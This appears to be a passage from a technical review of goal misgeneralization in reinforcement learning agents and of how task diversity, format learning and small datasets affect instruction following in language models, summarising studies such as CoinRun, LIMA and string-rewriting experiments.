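Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. This is goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its skills but pursued something other than the coin. Running to the right was a proxy that had earned exactly the same reward as getting the coin throughout training.

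The CoinRun agent got a reward during training but no goal as input, so its policy is π(a | s) rather than π(a | s, g) in the earlier notation. Nobody could tell it to fetch the coin at test time, and it never had to choose between two goals in the same level. The XLand agent could receive different goals in the same world, so an agent that ignored the goal would often have missed the reward.

To see whether a different kind of variety would help, Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Each of these levels can serve as a distinguishing case, a training case in which the intended goal and the proxy call for different behaviour. When 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent missed the coin and ran to the end far less often than before. The failure became rarer still as the share rose. (They plot the rates but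 do not give them as figures.)

Even when training included no levels with a moved coin, the agent missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible. So it had learned something about the coin, but not enough to stop for it reliably.

It is also hard to tell which proxy an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent consisted of an actor, which chose the actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates at the end wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was present. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. If the actor had learned to go to the wall, it should have stopped there. Instead, it kept running through the wall in all 114 cases where it reached it, so the actor and critic had learned different proxies from the same levels.

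In a maze game, the agent had to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner. As the region grew, the agent did better on mazes where the cheese could be in any position, but it continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Going to the corner works almost as well when the cheese moves only slightly, which may be why the proxy lasted longer here than in CoinRun, where a coin could be anywhere in the level.

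They argue that goal misgeneralization has two preconditions. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new situations, and some proxy must match the goal in training but not in testing. On this account, more variety can replace one kind of failure with another. An agent trained on a few levels will probably get stuck on a new one, whereas an agent trained on 100,000 levels will cross it competently but miss the coin.

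### Two rules that fit the same training data

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general definition, which also covers systems trained without rewards. Suppose that two functions both perform well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Training can produce either one, depending on what the network learns most easily and on chance, such as the random starting values of its parameters. The resulting model shows goal misgeneralization if its behaviour in the test setting fits some other goal, even though it could carry out the intended task there with a little further tuning or a better prompt.

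In CoinRun, f₁ goes to the coin and f₂ goes to the right-hand end. They agree on every level where the coin is at that end, so another million such levels would not distinguish them. Similarly, more film reviews would not help a language model if they all came with a request for their sentiment.

Shah and colleagues also found an example in a language model. They prompted Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, with ten sample dialogues. In each, the user asked for the value of an expression with two unknowns, such as j + o − 6, and the computer asked for both values before answering. Gopher then handled new expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when the user asked for 6 + 2, its output was "What's 6?" before it gave the answer.

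All ten examples fit both the rule "ask for any unknown values, then answer" and the rule "ask at least one question, then answer". Gopher's responses followed the second rule, even though the prompt also included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. Gopher asked the right number of questions when there were one or three unknowns, so it had not simply learned to ask two.

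Shah and colleagues did no further training on Gopher, so this is evidence about learning from examples in a prompt and cannot show that instruction tuning produces the same failure. Gopher is also long out of date, and the 2026 results on reversed sentiment labels test instruction-tuned models more directly.

Shah and colleagues also discuss InstructGPT, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting although its developers had trained it to be harmless. They are unsure whether this counts as goal misgeneralization, because the people rating the model's answers had been told to put helpfulness first. Training may have rewarded such advice, in which case the model had learned what its raters preferred.

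In another of their experiments, an agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters in a small grid world. It could pick up shields, which destroy a monster on contact but earn no reward in themselves. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around it during training. In longer tests, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, whereas an agent trained on 100-step episodes did not. Shah and colleagues describe the remedy as more diverse training, but the longer episodes helped because they included situations without monsters, where collecting shields wasted time.

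They also repeated the CoinRun remedy and found that varying the training levels prevented the failure. They warn that developers can do this only if they anticipate what will need to vary, which is difficult even for image classifiers. Many of their examples were designed to produce the failure, so we can't infer much from them about how common it is.

### How much weight rare cases get

A training set may already contain distinguishing cases that are too rare to have much effect. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how rare these cases can be before training fails and whether a different training objective helps.

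Write V(π, θ) for the total reward that policy π earns on average in level θ, with later rewards counting for less. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises expected value, which means the average of V over levels drawn from a fixed distribution. A type of level that makes up 1% of the distribution contributes 1% of that average. The alternative is to minimise regret, the difference between what the policy earns in a level and what the best possible policy would earn there:

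G(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

In minimax regret training, an adversary (a program that selects training levels) searches for levels where the current policy has the most regret, and the policy trains on those. The aim is a policy whose worst regret is as small as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret because choosing the levels with the lowest reward can fail when some levels have a low maximum reward.

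In their terms, a level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible reward for the true goal by more than a set amount C. Suppose a mouse searches mazes for cheese, the cheese is in the corner in 99% of mazes, and finding it gives a reward of 1. A policy that always goes to the corner gets an average reward of 0.99 if we ignore the delay in reaching the cheese. In practice, training stops at a nearly optimal policy. If it can stop at any policy within 0.02 of the best average reward, it can stop at the corner policy. But that policy's regret is 1 in a maze with the cheese elsewhere, so an adversary that maximises regret would pick those mazes.

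Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of both points. Suppose rewards are scaled between 0 and 1, a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, and training may miss the optimum by up to ε. If α is no larger than ε, at least one policy that pursues the proxy counts as nearly optimal in training. In deployment, where a share β of the levels are distinguishing, that policy falls short of the best possible reward by more than β × C.

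Their second theorem is that any policy within ε of the minimax regret optimum is also within ε of the best possible reward in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. The proof relies on the policy being able to see which level it is in, so that one policy could in principle be optimal in every level and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level. The guarantee covers only levels the adversary can choose, and it needs some adjustment if the agent cannot see the whole level.

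The first theorem establishes only that a bad policy can pass as nearly optimal. Whether training finds that policy is an empirical question, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran experiments in three grid worlds. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained with none and with nothing else. The agents again received no goal as input. With ordinary training, they needed the following shares to pursue the true goal:

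| Grid world | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | About 10% |

In the third environment, the agent gets a reward for opening chests and needs a key for each one. Collecting every key is a good strategy when keys are scarce, but it wastes time when there are more keys than chests.

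The shares differ tenfold between worlds, and 2% was enough to make a large difference in CoinRun, so there is no reason to expect one share to work everywhere.

Training on levels with high regret usually worked with fewer distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one adversary that stores and replays high-regret levels and another that also makes small changes to them. When the cheese was usually in the corner, both worked with 1% of distinguishing levels, and some versions worked with less. The strongest version, which edited levels and calculated the best possible reward exactly, avoided the failure in all three worlds even when only 1 in 100,000 of the underlying levels was distinguishing.

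That version used information that developers normally lack. A practical adversary has to estimate the best possible reward, and the one in these experiments used the highest reward the agent had achieved so far in each level. In keys and chests, the agent rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimates were too low and those levels appeared to have little regret. The adversary that edited levels then did worse than ordinary training. The practical methods also failed when distinguishing levels were very rare, because the adversary hardly ever found one to replay.

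If the original distribution has no distinguishing levels, replay cannot help, but editing levels can if the edits can create distinguishing ones. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed such edits, the agent could learn the true goal. Their method does not require anyone to know the proxy in advance, but it assumes that the reward is correct in the rare cases. If the reward is wrong there, giving those cases more weight would train the agent to do the wrong thing.

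### Three propositions to test on language models

The results for agents suggest three propositions about instruction-tuned language models.

1. **Training on a wide range of instructions enables a model to follow new ones.** Researchers can test this by increasing the number of different instructions while keeping the total number of examples fixed, and then measuring performance on held-out types of task. They also have to check that the model uses the test instruction, for example by replacing it with a different one for the same input.
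2. **Variety does not remove a proxy if the training data never separate it from the instruction.** If every film review in training comes with a request for its sentiment, adding thousands of unrelated tasks should do little to stop the model from giving the true label when the instruction asks for the opposite. If the failure rate falls substantially anyway, the model has learned from other tasks to use the instruction, which was impossible for a CoinRun agent with no goal input.
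3. **A small number of distinguishing cases can remove the proxy if training gives them enough weight.** Adding conflicting instructions to a few percent of the reviews should reduce the failure rate, and repeating those examples more often should reduce it further. The agent experiments dealt with one proxy at a time, so a test on language models should also include conflicting instructions for familiar tasks that had none in training.

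## 2022 to 2024: evidence that models can score well without using the instruction

When researchers changed or removed the instructions, performance often barely fell. They were testing whether models had learned to follow instructions, as the rise in held-out scores with more training tasks had suggested. Wei and colleagues had already shown that FLAN did worse when trained without any instructions. The later experiments usually left some text in the instruction's place, so they could test whether its meaning mattered.

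### Misleading prompts that worked

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 prompt templates for natural language inference. Each prompt contained two sentences, and the right answer was "yes" if the second followed from the first and "no" otherwise. The templates differed in what they asked:

| Kind of template | Text added to the two sentences |
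|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock |
| Null | None |

Webson and Pavlick trained models on between 4 and 256 labelled examples, using one template (the text added to each example) at a time, and measured accuracy on RTE, an inference dataset. They tested the largest models with only 16 examples, and put GPT-3's examples in the prompt instead of training on them. All eight models learned about as well with irrelevant templates, such as a remark about fish stock, as with instructive ones. Six did significantly worse with at least one of the two misleading kinds, and seven did worse with no added text, so the models didn't simply ignore the templates.

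The labelled examples weaken this result because they already show the model what to do, so the tests without examples are stronger evidence. Only the T0 models scored well above chance in those tests, and the 3-billion-parameter T0 did about as well with misleading templates as with instructive ones. T0++, an 11-billion-parameter version trained on more datasets, did significantly better with instructive templates than with any other kind. The ordinary T0 of the same size showed no significant difference between instructive and moderately misleading templates. This is limited evidence that more varied training makes a model more sensitive to what an instruction means.

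Even T0++ scored 78% when the template asked "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model that answered that question would always say "yes" and score 52.7%. T0++ had no inference tasks in its instruction tuning, so it was not just repeating a response it had learned from them. Perhaps it treated any yes-or-no question after two sentences as a question about whether the sentences agree.

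The meanings of the answer words affected the models' performance much more than the template, the sentence that told them what to do. With 32 training examples, the median accuracy of ALBERT, a small language model, was 22.2 points lower when "no" stood for "follows" and "yes" for "does not follow". The 3-billion-parameter T0 also learned faster from an absurd question with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a sensible one with "cat" and "dog".

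### How much a model gains from knowing the answer format

A model can score surprisingly well if it has learned only which answers are allowed. Suppose a test contains 100 film reviews, half of them positive, and accepts only the exact words "positive" and "negative" as answers. An untuned model gives one of these labels for 20 reviews and gets 16 right. For the other 80 it writes something else, such as another review, so its score is 16%.

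Now suppose that training teaches the model only to answer with one of the two labels. If it guesses at random, it scores about 50%. If it can judge all the reviews as well as it judged the original 20, it scores 80%. In neither case has it learned anything about sentiment or about what the instruction means. More generally,

exact-match score = f × a

where f is the share of answers that are permitted labels and a is the accuracy among those answers. With k equally common labels, random guessing gives a = 1/k.

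In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model on 756 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, using one example per task. On held-out classification tasks, the share of outputs that were permitted labels rose from 27% to 97%. The exact-match score rose from 12.8% to 43%, about the same as the 42.6% from guessing randomly among the permitted labels.

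By the formula above, accuracy among the permitted answers was about 47% before tuning and 44% after it. These estimates are rough, because the untuned model may have given valid labels mainly on easier tasks, but they suggest that nearly all the improvement came from learning the format. With 200 examples per task, the score reached 52%, so the model eventually learned more than the format. Even then, guessing within the format could account for about three quarters of the total gain.

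Format also helps explain T0's low score on Super-NaturalInstructions, which Wang and colleagues had attributed to an unfamiliar style of instruction. Only about 65% of T0's answers to the classification tasks were permitted labels. When Kung and Peng restricted it to those labels, its exact-match score rose from 34.0% to 51.3%. A 770-million-parameter version of Tk-Instruct trained on 10 examples per task scored 47.1% under the same restriction. T0 had therefore transferred more of what it learned to these tasks than its original score indicated.

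### Training without the task description

Kung and Peng also trained models on definitions that no longer described the task. For a task that involves choosing which of two sentences makes a story implausible, they replaced the whole definition with "Label: 1. Label: 2." If a task had no fixed set of labels, they usually deleted the definition. Models trained and tested on these stripped definitions did almost as well as models given the full ones, whether training used 10 examples per task or 800.

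A second experiment kept the definitions but included a worked example with a wrong answer in each training prompt. With up to 50 training examples per task, the wrong answers made almost no difference. With 200, the models trained on correct worked examples did slightly better.

They concluded that models may be learning superficial patterns, but the prompts still contained other information about the task. The stripped definitions came with two correct worked examples, from which a model can often infer the task, and the wrong examples came with a full definition. A test with T0 is less open to this objection, because its prompts normally contain no worked examples. The 3-billion-parameter version scored 60.7 when trained and tested with only the labels, or with no prompt at all for tasks without labels, compared with 61.9 with the original prompts.

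The tests probably explain much of why models can score well without using the instruction. The input and the list of labels are often enough to identify the task, as when film reviews always come with a request for their sentiment.

Kung and Peng also found that Alpaca, a LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 varied instructions with responses from an OpenAI model, did rely on definitions. They tested the 7-billion-parameter version on Super-NaturalInstructions without further training. Stripping the definitions lowered its score from 44.4 to 34.8 on free-text tasks, but only from 45.1 to 41.7 on classification tasks, where the labels remained. A LLaMA model that they trained directly on the collection lost about 3 points on both kinds of task when training and testing both used stripped definitions. Training on varied instructions may have made Alpaca depend more on their content, but its training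 data also differed in many other ways.

### A thousand examples can produce a usable assistant

If instruction tuning mostly teaches a model how to present its answers, a small training set should be enough. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from online forums and how-to articles, wrote 200, and took one from each of 50 Super-NaturalInstructions tasks. The prompts varied, but the responses were all in the style of a helpful assistant.

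"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" proposes the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later tuning teaches it which formats to use with users.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses with those of other models on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's response or saw no clear difference in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57% of its comparisons. LIMA also did better than a 65-billion-parameter model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. The research team wrote 230 of the test prompts, and acknowledged that the people writing training and test prompts had been in contact and shared some assumptions.

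The team ran smaller experiments to find out what made the data work. They trained 7-billion-parameter models and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of the responses. Training on up to 16 times as many examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange did not improve the grades. But models trained on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples scored higher than models trained on 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. This suggests variety mattered more than quantity, although the two sites also differ in other ways.

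Later results were less favourable to small datasets. In 2025 experiments, Chatterjee and colleagues tuned five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on the LIMA data, on 52,000 Alpaca examples, and on 150,000 examples from the Tülu mixture. With the usual loss, LIMA gave every model its lowest average over five benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 45.5 with LIMA, 52.5 with Alpaca and 54.1 with Tülu. The benchmarks covered more than the LIMA study did, including exam questions and verifiable constraints as well as chat. The models were also much smaller than the LIMA model, so they may have needed more examples.

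### Following instructions after training on responses alone

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, went further and trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 1,030 responses from the LIMA data with the instructions removed. In the earlier notation, this taught the models p(y) rather than p(y | I, x). They also trained models on one narrow task at a time, such as writing a poem from its title.

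A language model acting as judge compared each result with the same model tuned in the ordinary way on the full LIMA data. A win rate of 50% would mean that the two were equally good:

| Training data | Llama 2, win rate (%) | OLMo, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| LIMA responses without instructions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Requests for Python code | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Maths word problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
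| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

The models trained on responses alone could not have learned from this data which response belongs to which instruction. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models learned this in pretraining, but that an untuned model gives all helpful responses too low a probability to produce them. They tested this by comparing the probability of the right response to an instruction with that of a good response to a different one. The untuned Llama 2 gave the right response the higher probability 80.4% of the time, and 77.4% after ordinary instruction tuning. Raising the probability of helpful-sounding text in general may therefore be enough to make a model follow instructions, because it already usually ranks the right response above others.

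The results from narrow tasks are more surprising. A model trained on poems could explain in ordinary prose how US states got their names, even though poems are a bad template for most answers. The model trained on maths problems also gave ordinary answers to most requests, although it tended to end them with four hash signs and a number, as in its training data. When a request resembled a maths problem, it used the full maths format. The exception was the model trained on chess games, which almost always produced a chess game, whatever the instruction, so narrow training can sometimes make a model ignore the request.

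Hewitt and colleagues even got some instruction following without any training. They multiplied the untuned model's probability for each next token w, given the text x so far, by a probability from three hand-written rules:

p(w | x) ∝ p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x)

The rules made the model more likely to stop as its response grew longer, penalised repeated tokens, and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. None of them used the content of the instruction. The win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4% with all the rules in place, and removing any one of them lowered it to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

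Pretraining data might already contain instruction-tuning examples, which would make these results less surprising. OLMo's developers did not intentionally include any, and its results are similar to Llama 2's. The 43% win rate is against a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on about 1,000 examples, so it shows that instructions added little to that kind of training. It does not show that a model trained on responses alone matches a strong assistant.

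Chatterjee and colleagues later found that models trained to predict only the prompts, with no loss on the responses, also followed instructions better than their untuned versions in many cases.

### Two explanations and what they predict

One explanation for the success of instruction tuning is that it teaches a model how to get from an instruction to the behaviour it asks for. The other is that pretraining has already taught this, and tuning brings the ability out by teaching the model what a response should look like. They make different predictions:

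| Change | If tuning teaches the model to follow instructions | If tuning brings out an ability from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| More varied training tasks | Continued improvement on new kinds of instruction | Little improvement once training covers the main response formats |
| Training without instructions | Poor instruction following | Little harm on ordinary requests |
| Instructions that ask for unusual behaviour | Improvement with enough varied training | Little improvement from adding more ordinary tasks |

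Hewitt and colleagues' results strongly favour the second explanation for ordinary requests, but that explanation accounts less well for the gains from adding tasks. In Kung and Peng's experiments, training on one example from each of 756 tasks taught the model the label format almost perfectly. More examples still raised its classification score by another 9 points, so something other than its knowledge of the permitted labels must have improved.

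Both explanations could be right, but for different instructions. The web has many requests for recipes followed by recipes, so a model gets plenty of practice at answering them during pretraining. The web probably has few positive reviews followed by a request for the wrong sentiment label. More varied instruction tuning might therefore help little with recipe requests but a great deal with unusual ones.

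The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is also too vague to settle the matter. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters of the hypothesis rely on three kinds of evidence: tuning on few examples, changing few parameters, and using prompts alone. It also criticises the hypothesis for not defining terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that earlier studies show only that superficial methods work to some degree.

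*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that when models were tuned for tasks such as maths, their style and formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples. Their performance kept rising roughly as a power of the number of examples, mainly because their reasoning improved. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar split in a 1-billion-parameter model, where a little tuning taught the form of the answers and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning. A small dataset may therefore be enough to teach the format while leaving plenty to learn about the task.

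### Good chat and exact obedience are different measures

Most of the evidence that little tuning is needed comes from judges comparing answers to ordinary requests. Any clear and accurate answer will satisfy someone who asks how US states got their names, and a model can give one by responding to the topic. A request for exactly three sentences, or for the opposite of the true label, requires the model to follow a specific instruction. The reversed labels used by Farajidizaji and Raina test whether a model can do this, unlike win rates on general requests.

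Zhou and colleagues found such a weakness in LIMA. An early version could not reliably follow requests for a particular structure, such as a summary in bullet points. After they added six training examples with formatting constraints, the responses to a few test prompts improved greatly. The new model could write a marketing plan with the requested sections, although it had not trained on one. This fits the idea that tuning brings out an existing ability, since six examples can hardly teach much. But the original 1,000 examples had not been enough, so the kinds of instruction they covered still mattered.

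*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) shows chat quality and exact instruction-following moving in opposite directions. The study compared training on a full dataset with training on a selected 10% of it, using two models and two datasets. In all four combinations, a language model judging open-ended answers preferred those from the model trained on the selected 10%. Its wins exceeded its losses by 17% to 31% of the test prompts.

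On IFEval, a benchmark of verifiable constraints, models trained on the full dataset did best in all four combinations, beating the best of five selection methods by about 1 to 6.5 points. The largest gap was for Llama 3.1 trained on a version of the Alpaca data, which scored 48.8 with the full dataset and 42.4 with the best selection. On the same data, the judge had clearly preferred the answers of the model trained on the smaller set.

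Han and Huang conclude that following instructions depends more on having enough data than on its quality. But their experiment can't separate the effects of more examples, more training steps and more distinct instructions. Every model trained for three passes through its data, so a model trained on the full dataset had ten times as many examples and steps as one trained on a 10% subset, as well as more distinct instructions. The IFEval comparison also lacks a random 10% subset, so it can't show whether scores fell because there was less data or because of how the selection methods chose it.

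## 2023 to 2026: controlled experiments on how many different instructions are needed

Artificial tasks let researchers separate effects that Han and Huang's experiment could not. A program can generate any number of tasks, with any number of examples of each, and control how much the tasks resemble one another. Researchers can also train a model from scratch, so it knows nothing about the tasks in advance. In these experiments, as the number of training tasks grew, models often changed quite suddenly from relying on familiar tasks to handling new ones. The number of tasks needed ranged from a few hundred to tens of thousands.

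### A threshold in linear regression

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied in-context learning, where a model infers a task from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. Each of their tasks is a vector w of eight hidden numbers. The prompt contains up to 16 examples, each with an input x, also eight numbers, and an output

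y = w · x + noise

The model has to predict each output from the examples before it. There is no instruction, so it must infer w.

Raventós and colleagues drew M vectors at random and trained a transformer on 128 million prompts, so the model saw about 2 million prompts per vector when M was 64 and about 3,900 when M was 32,768. They then tested it on new vectors from the same distribution and compared its predictions with those of two formulas.

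One formula takes a weighted average of the training vectors:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the total squared error that training vector wᵢ makes on the examples in the prompt, and σ² is the variance of the noise. No method can do better than this on the training tasks.

The other formula is ridge regression, which is optimal if w can be any vector from the distribution:

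ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X contains the inputs in the prompt, y contains the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression fits a vector to the examples, shrinks it slightly towards zero, and does not use the training vectors.

Suppose each task has one hidden number instead of eight, and the training tasks are "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 3". The prompt shows that 1 gives −1 and 2 gives −2, so the new task is "multiply by −1". With a noise variance of 0.25, the weighted average puts almost all its weight on "multiply by 1", the closer of the two training tasks, and predicts 3 for an input of 3. Ridge regression estimates the hidden number as −0.95 and predicts −2.9.

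With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the weighted average. It was nearly optimal on the training tasks but did badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions became closer to those of ridge regression.

To find where the change happens, Raventós and colleagues increased the number of prompts per task without adding tasks. They found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, the extra prompts brought the model closer to the weighted average and made it worse at new tasks, while above it they brought the model closer to ridge regression.

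This is surprising because the weighted average has a lower training loss, so a model above the threshold is moving away from the best solution to the problem it was trained on. Training a smaller network for four times as long did not change the threshold. Raventós and colleagues suspect that this shift away from the best solution comes from some form of implicit regularization, a tendency of training to favour certain solutions, but they do not identify which form.

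The threshold depended on the network and the task. The smaller network's threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. For larger networks, the threshold roughly doubled each time the count of hidden numbers doubled, reaching about 65,536 tasks with 32 hidden numbers. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

A smaller network can memorise less, so its lower threshold suggests that models switch when memorising the tasks becomes too hard. This can't be the whole explanation, because the transformer also beat a version of the weighted average that blurred the training vectors to imitate imperfect memory.

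Below the threshold, the model matches a new task to familiar ones, which is one of the two possibilities for instruction-tuned models. But the models in this experiment receive examples instead of instructions. Raventós and colleagues also note that it is unclear how to divide ordinary text into tasks, so we can't directly determine which side of the threshold a language model is on.

### Following a rule for rewriting strings

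The string-rewriting experiments are closer to instruction tuning because the prompt states the task as a rule. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) gives the example of replacing *iss* with *art*, which turns *mississippi* into *martissippi*. The model should replace only the first match. If there is no match, as in *canada*, it should return the string unchanged.

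The team published four versions of this work in 2024 and 2025, adding experiments over time. The versions largely share the same string results, so they are not independent replications.

Zhang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style networks from scratch on one million examples and tested them on 100,000 examples with unseen rules. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never handled unseen rules, although each training rule had more than 3,000 examples. Models trained on 1,000 rules or more always handled them, even when each training rule had only a handful of examples. Zhang and colleagues put the change at around 400 rules, but elsewhere they treat 500 as the minimum.

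A model trained on few rules may not need the rule in its prompt. In *Only-IF*, the strings are usually 50 letters long and the patterns 20. A random string that long would almost never contain a particular 20-letter pattern by chance, so a familiar pattern in the string is enough to identify the rule. A model could memorise 300 patterns and their replacements, but memorising gets harder as the number of rules grows, while the general procedure stays the same. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for the sudden change.

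The models that succeeded on unseen rules must have used the rule, because the new replacement text appears nowhere else in the prompt. This is stronger evidence of instruction following than most held-out language tasks provide, because models can often infer those tasks from the input alone.

But Zhang and colleagues do not report a test of the hardest case, which pairs a familiar search pattern with a different replacement. A model that has often replaced *iss* with *art* might still write *art* when the rule specifies *xyz*. Such a test would be the equivalent of asking for the opposite sentiment label.

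The number of rules needed also depended on the variety of the input strings. In one experiment, the search pattern appeared a fixed number of times in each training string, while the test strings contained it between 1 and 20 times. The table gives accuracy on unseen rules:

| Times the pattern appeared in training strings | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
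| 1 | 0% | 0% | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 71% | 88% |
| 20 | 0% | 7% | 28% | 73% |
| 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 0% | 62% | 94% | 94% |

Accuracy reached 62% with 500 rules when the strings were varied, but only 71% with 2,000 rules when each string had exactly one match. More varied inputs could therefore partly make up for fewer rules, but no amount of input variety helped at 200 rules.

### Copying as a default

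Zhang and colleagues also trained models on data in which 10% to 50% of the rules had no match in the string. Models trained on few rules copied the input whenever they received an unseen rule, so they were correct only when there was nothing to replace. Models trained on about 400 rules or more handled unseen rules whether or not there was a match, and the share of examples without a match made little difference.

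Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how often copying is correct in training. If 10% of 100,000 examples have no match and the rest are split evenly among 100 rules, copying is correct in 10,000 examples, while each rule applies in only 900. Alternatively, the model may check only for the patterns it has memorised and return the string unchanged when it finds none. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

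A model can default to copying the input string, a simple behavior familiar from training tasks, and an average score could hide this. If half the test strings have no match, a model that always copies scores 50% without using the rule. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting results separately for strings with and without a match.

### When a few rules dominate the data

To imitate the uneven mix of tasks in real collections, Zhang and colleagues divided the million examples among the rules according to a power law, varying the split from nearly even to very uneven. Models trained on 10,000 or 100,000 rules did well at every level of unevenness. With 1,000 rules, accuracy fell steeply once the split became very uneven.

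They argue that a rule is hardly visible if it accounts for less than 0.1% of the examples, so a very uneven set of 1,000 rules is effectively fewer than 500. This can't be quite right, because 0.1% of their data is 1,000 examples, and models trained evenly on 100,000 rules succeeded with ten examples of each. Perhaps the most common rules take up so much of the training that the model gains little from learning anything more general.

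The rare rules in these experiments required the same procedure as the common ones, so learning either helped with both. But in the agent experiments, the rare distinguishing cases required different behaviour from the usual levels. The results here therefore don't show that a model that copes with uneven data would also learn from a few conflicting instructions among many ordinary ones.

### A thousand similar rules are not enough

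To separate the number of rules from their variety, Zhang and colleagues restricted the patterns to three families:

| Family | Example pattern |
|---|---|
| Repeated letters | *aaabbbccc* |
| A repeated block | *abcabc* |
| A block alternating with its mirror image | *abccbaabc* |

More repetitions make a family of patterns more restrictive. Zhang and colleagues trained models on highly repetitive patterns and tested them on patterns with fewer repetitions and on unrestricted ones. Models trained on one family could follow new rules with the same amount of repetition, but their reported accuracy on less restricted rules was zero. Combining repeated letters with repeated blocks did not help.

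Models trained on 5,000 rules from all three families combined did well on the less restricted rules, although those trained on 500 still failed. Models had more trouble with the less restricted patterns when the training patterns were more repetitive. It is unclear why adding the third family, mirrored patterns, made the difference. Zhang and colleagues report results for only one of the three possible pairs, so combining mirrored patterns with just one other family might have been enough.

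Goddard and colleagues found a similar result for regression, according to *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026). They measured diversity by the angle that the training tasks spanned. Transformers trained on tasks spanning less than about 120° failed on tasks outside the training range. Above about 120°, or 135° when the labels were noisy, they could handle the full range of tasks. Both experiments suggest that models need enough semantic diversity as well as enough tasks.

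### Rules for pretrained models

Pretrained models can already replace one string with another, so Zhang and colleagues needed a harder task for Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In their encrypted version, the model replaces a word, then shifts each letter of the replacement along the alphabet by a given number of places. For example, "The cat slept" becomes "The grj slept" when the model replaces "cat" with "dog" and shifts each letter by three places.

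The researchers tuned Llama 2 on 40,000 sentences. In both the tuning and test sets, 40% of the sentences did not contain the word to replace, so a model could score 40% by copying. Llama 2 got only those cases right when tuned on few different instructions, but learned to replace and encrypt as well when tuned on more. The tendency to copy by default therefore isn't limited to small models trained from scratch.

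The team also halved the training data at 9,000 instructions, which did harm only when they removed examples unevenly. This again suggests that a model can do without some examples as long as the data keeps a good spread of instructions.

*Diversification Catalyzes Language Models’ Instruction Generalization To Unseen Semantics* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2025) tests Mistral-7B, another pretrained model, on algebra. The prompt gives a rule such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b) and a long expression containing a part that fits it, such as (2x + 5)² − (3y − 6)². The model has to match a to 2x + 5 and b to 3y − 6, and rewrite only that part. The letters in the rule can stand for whole expressions, so finding an exact match is not enough.

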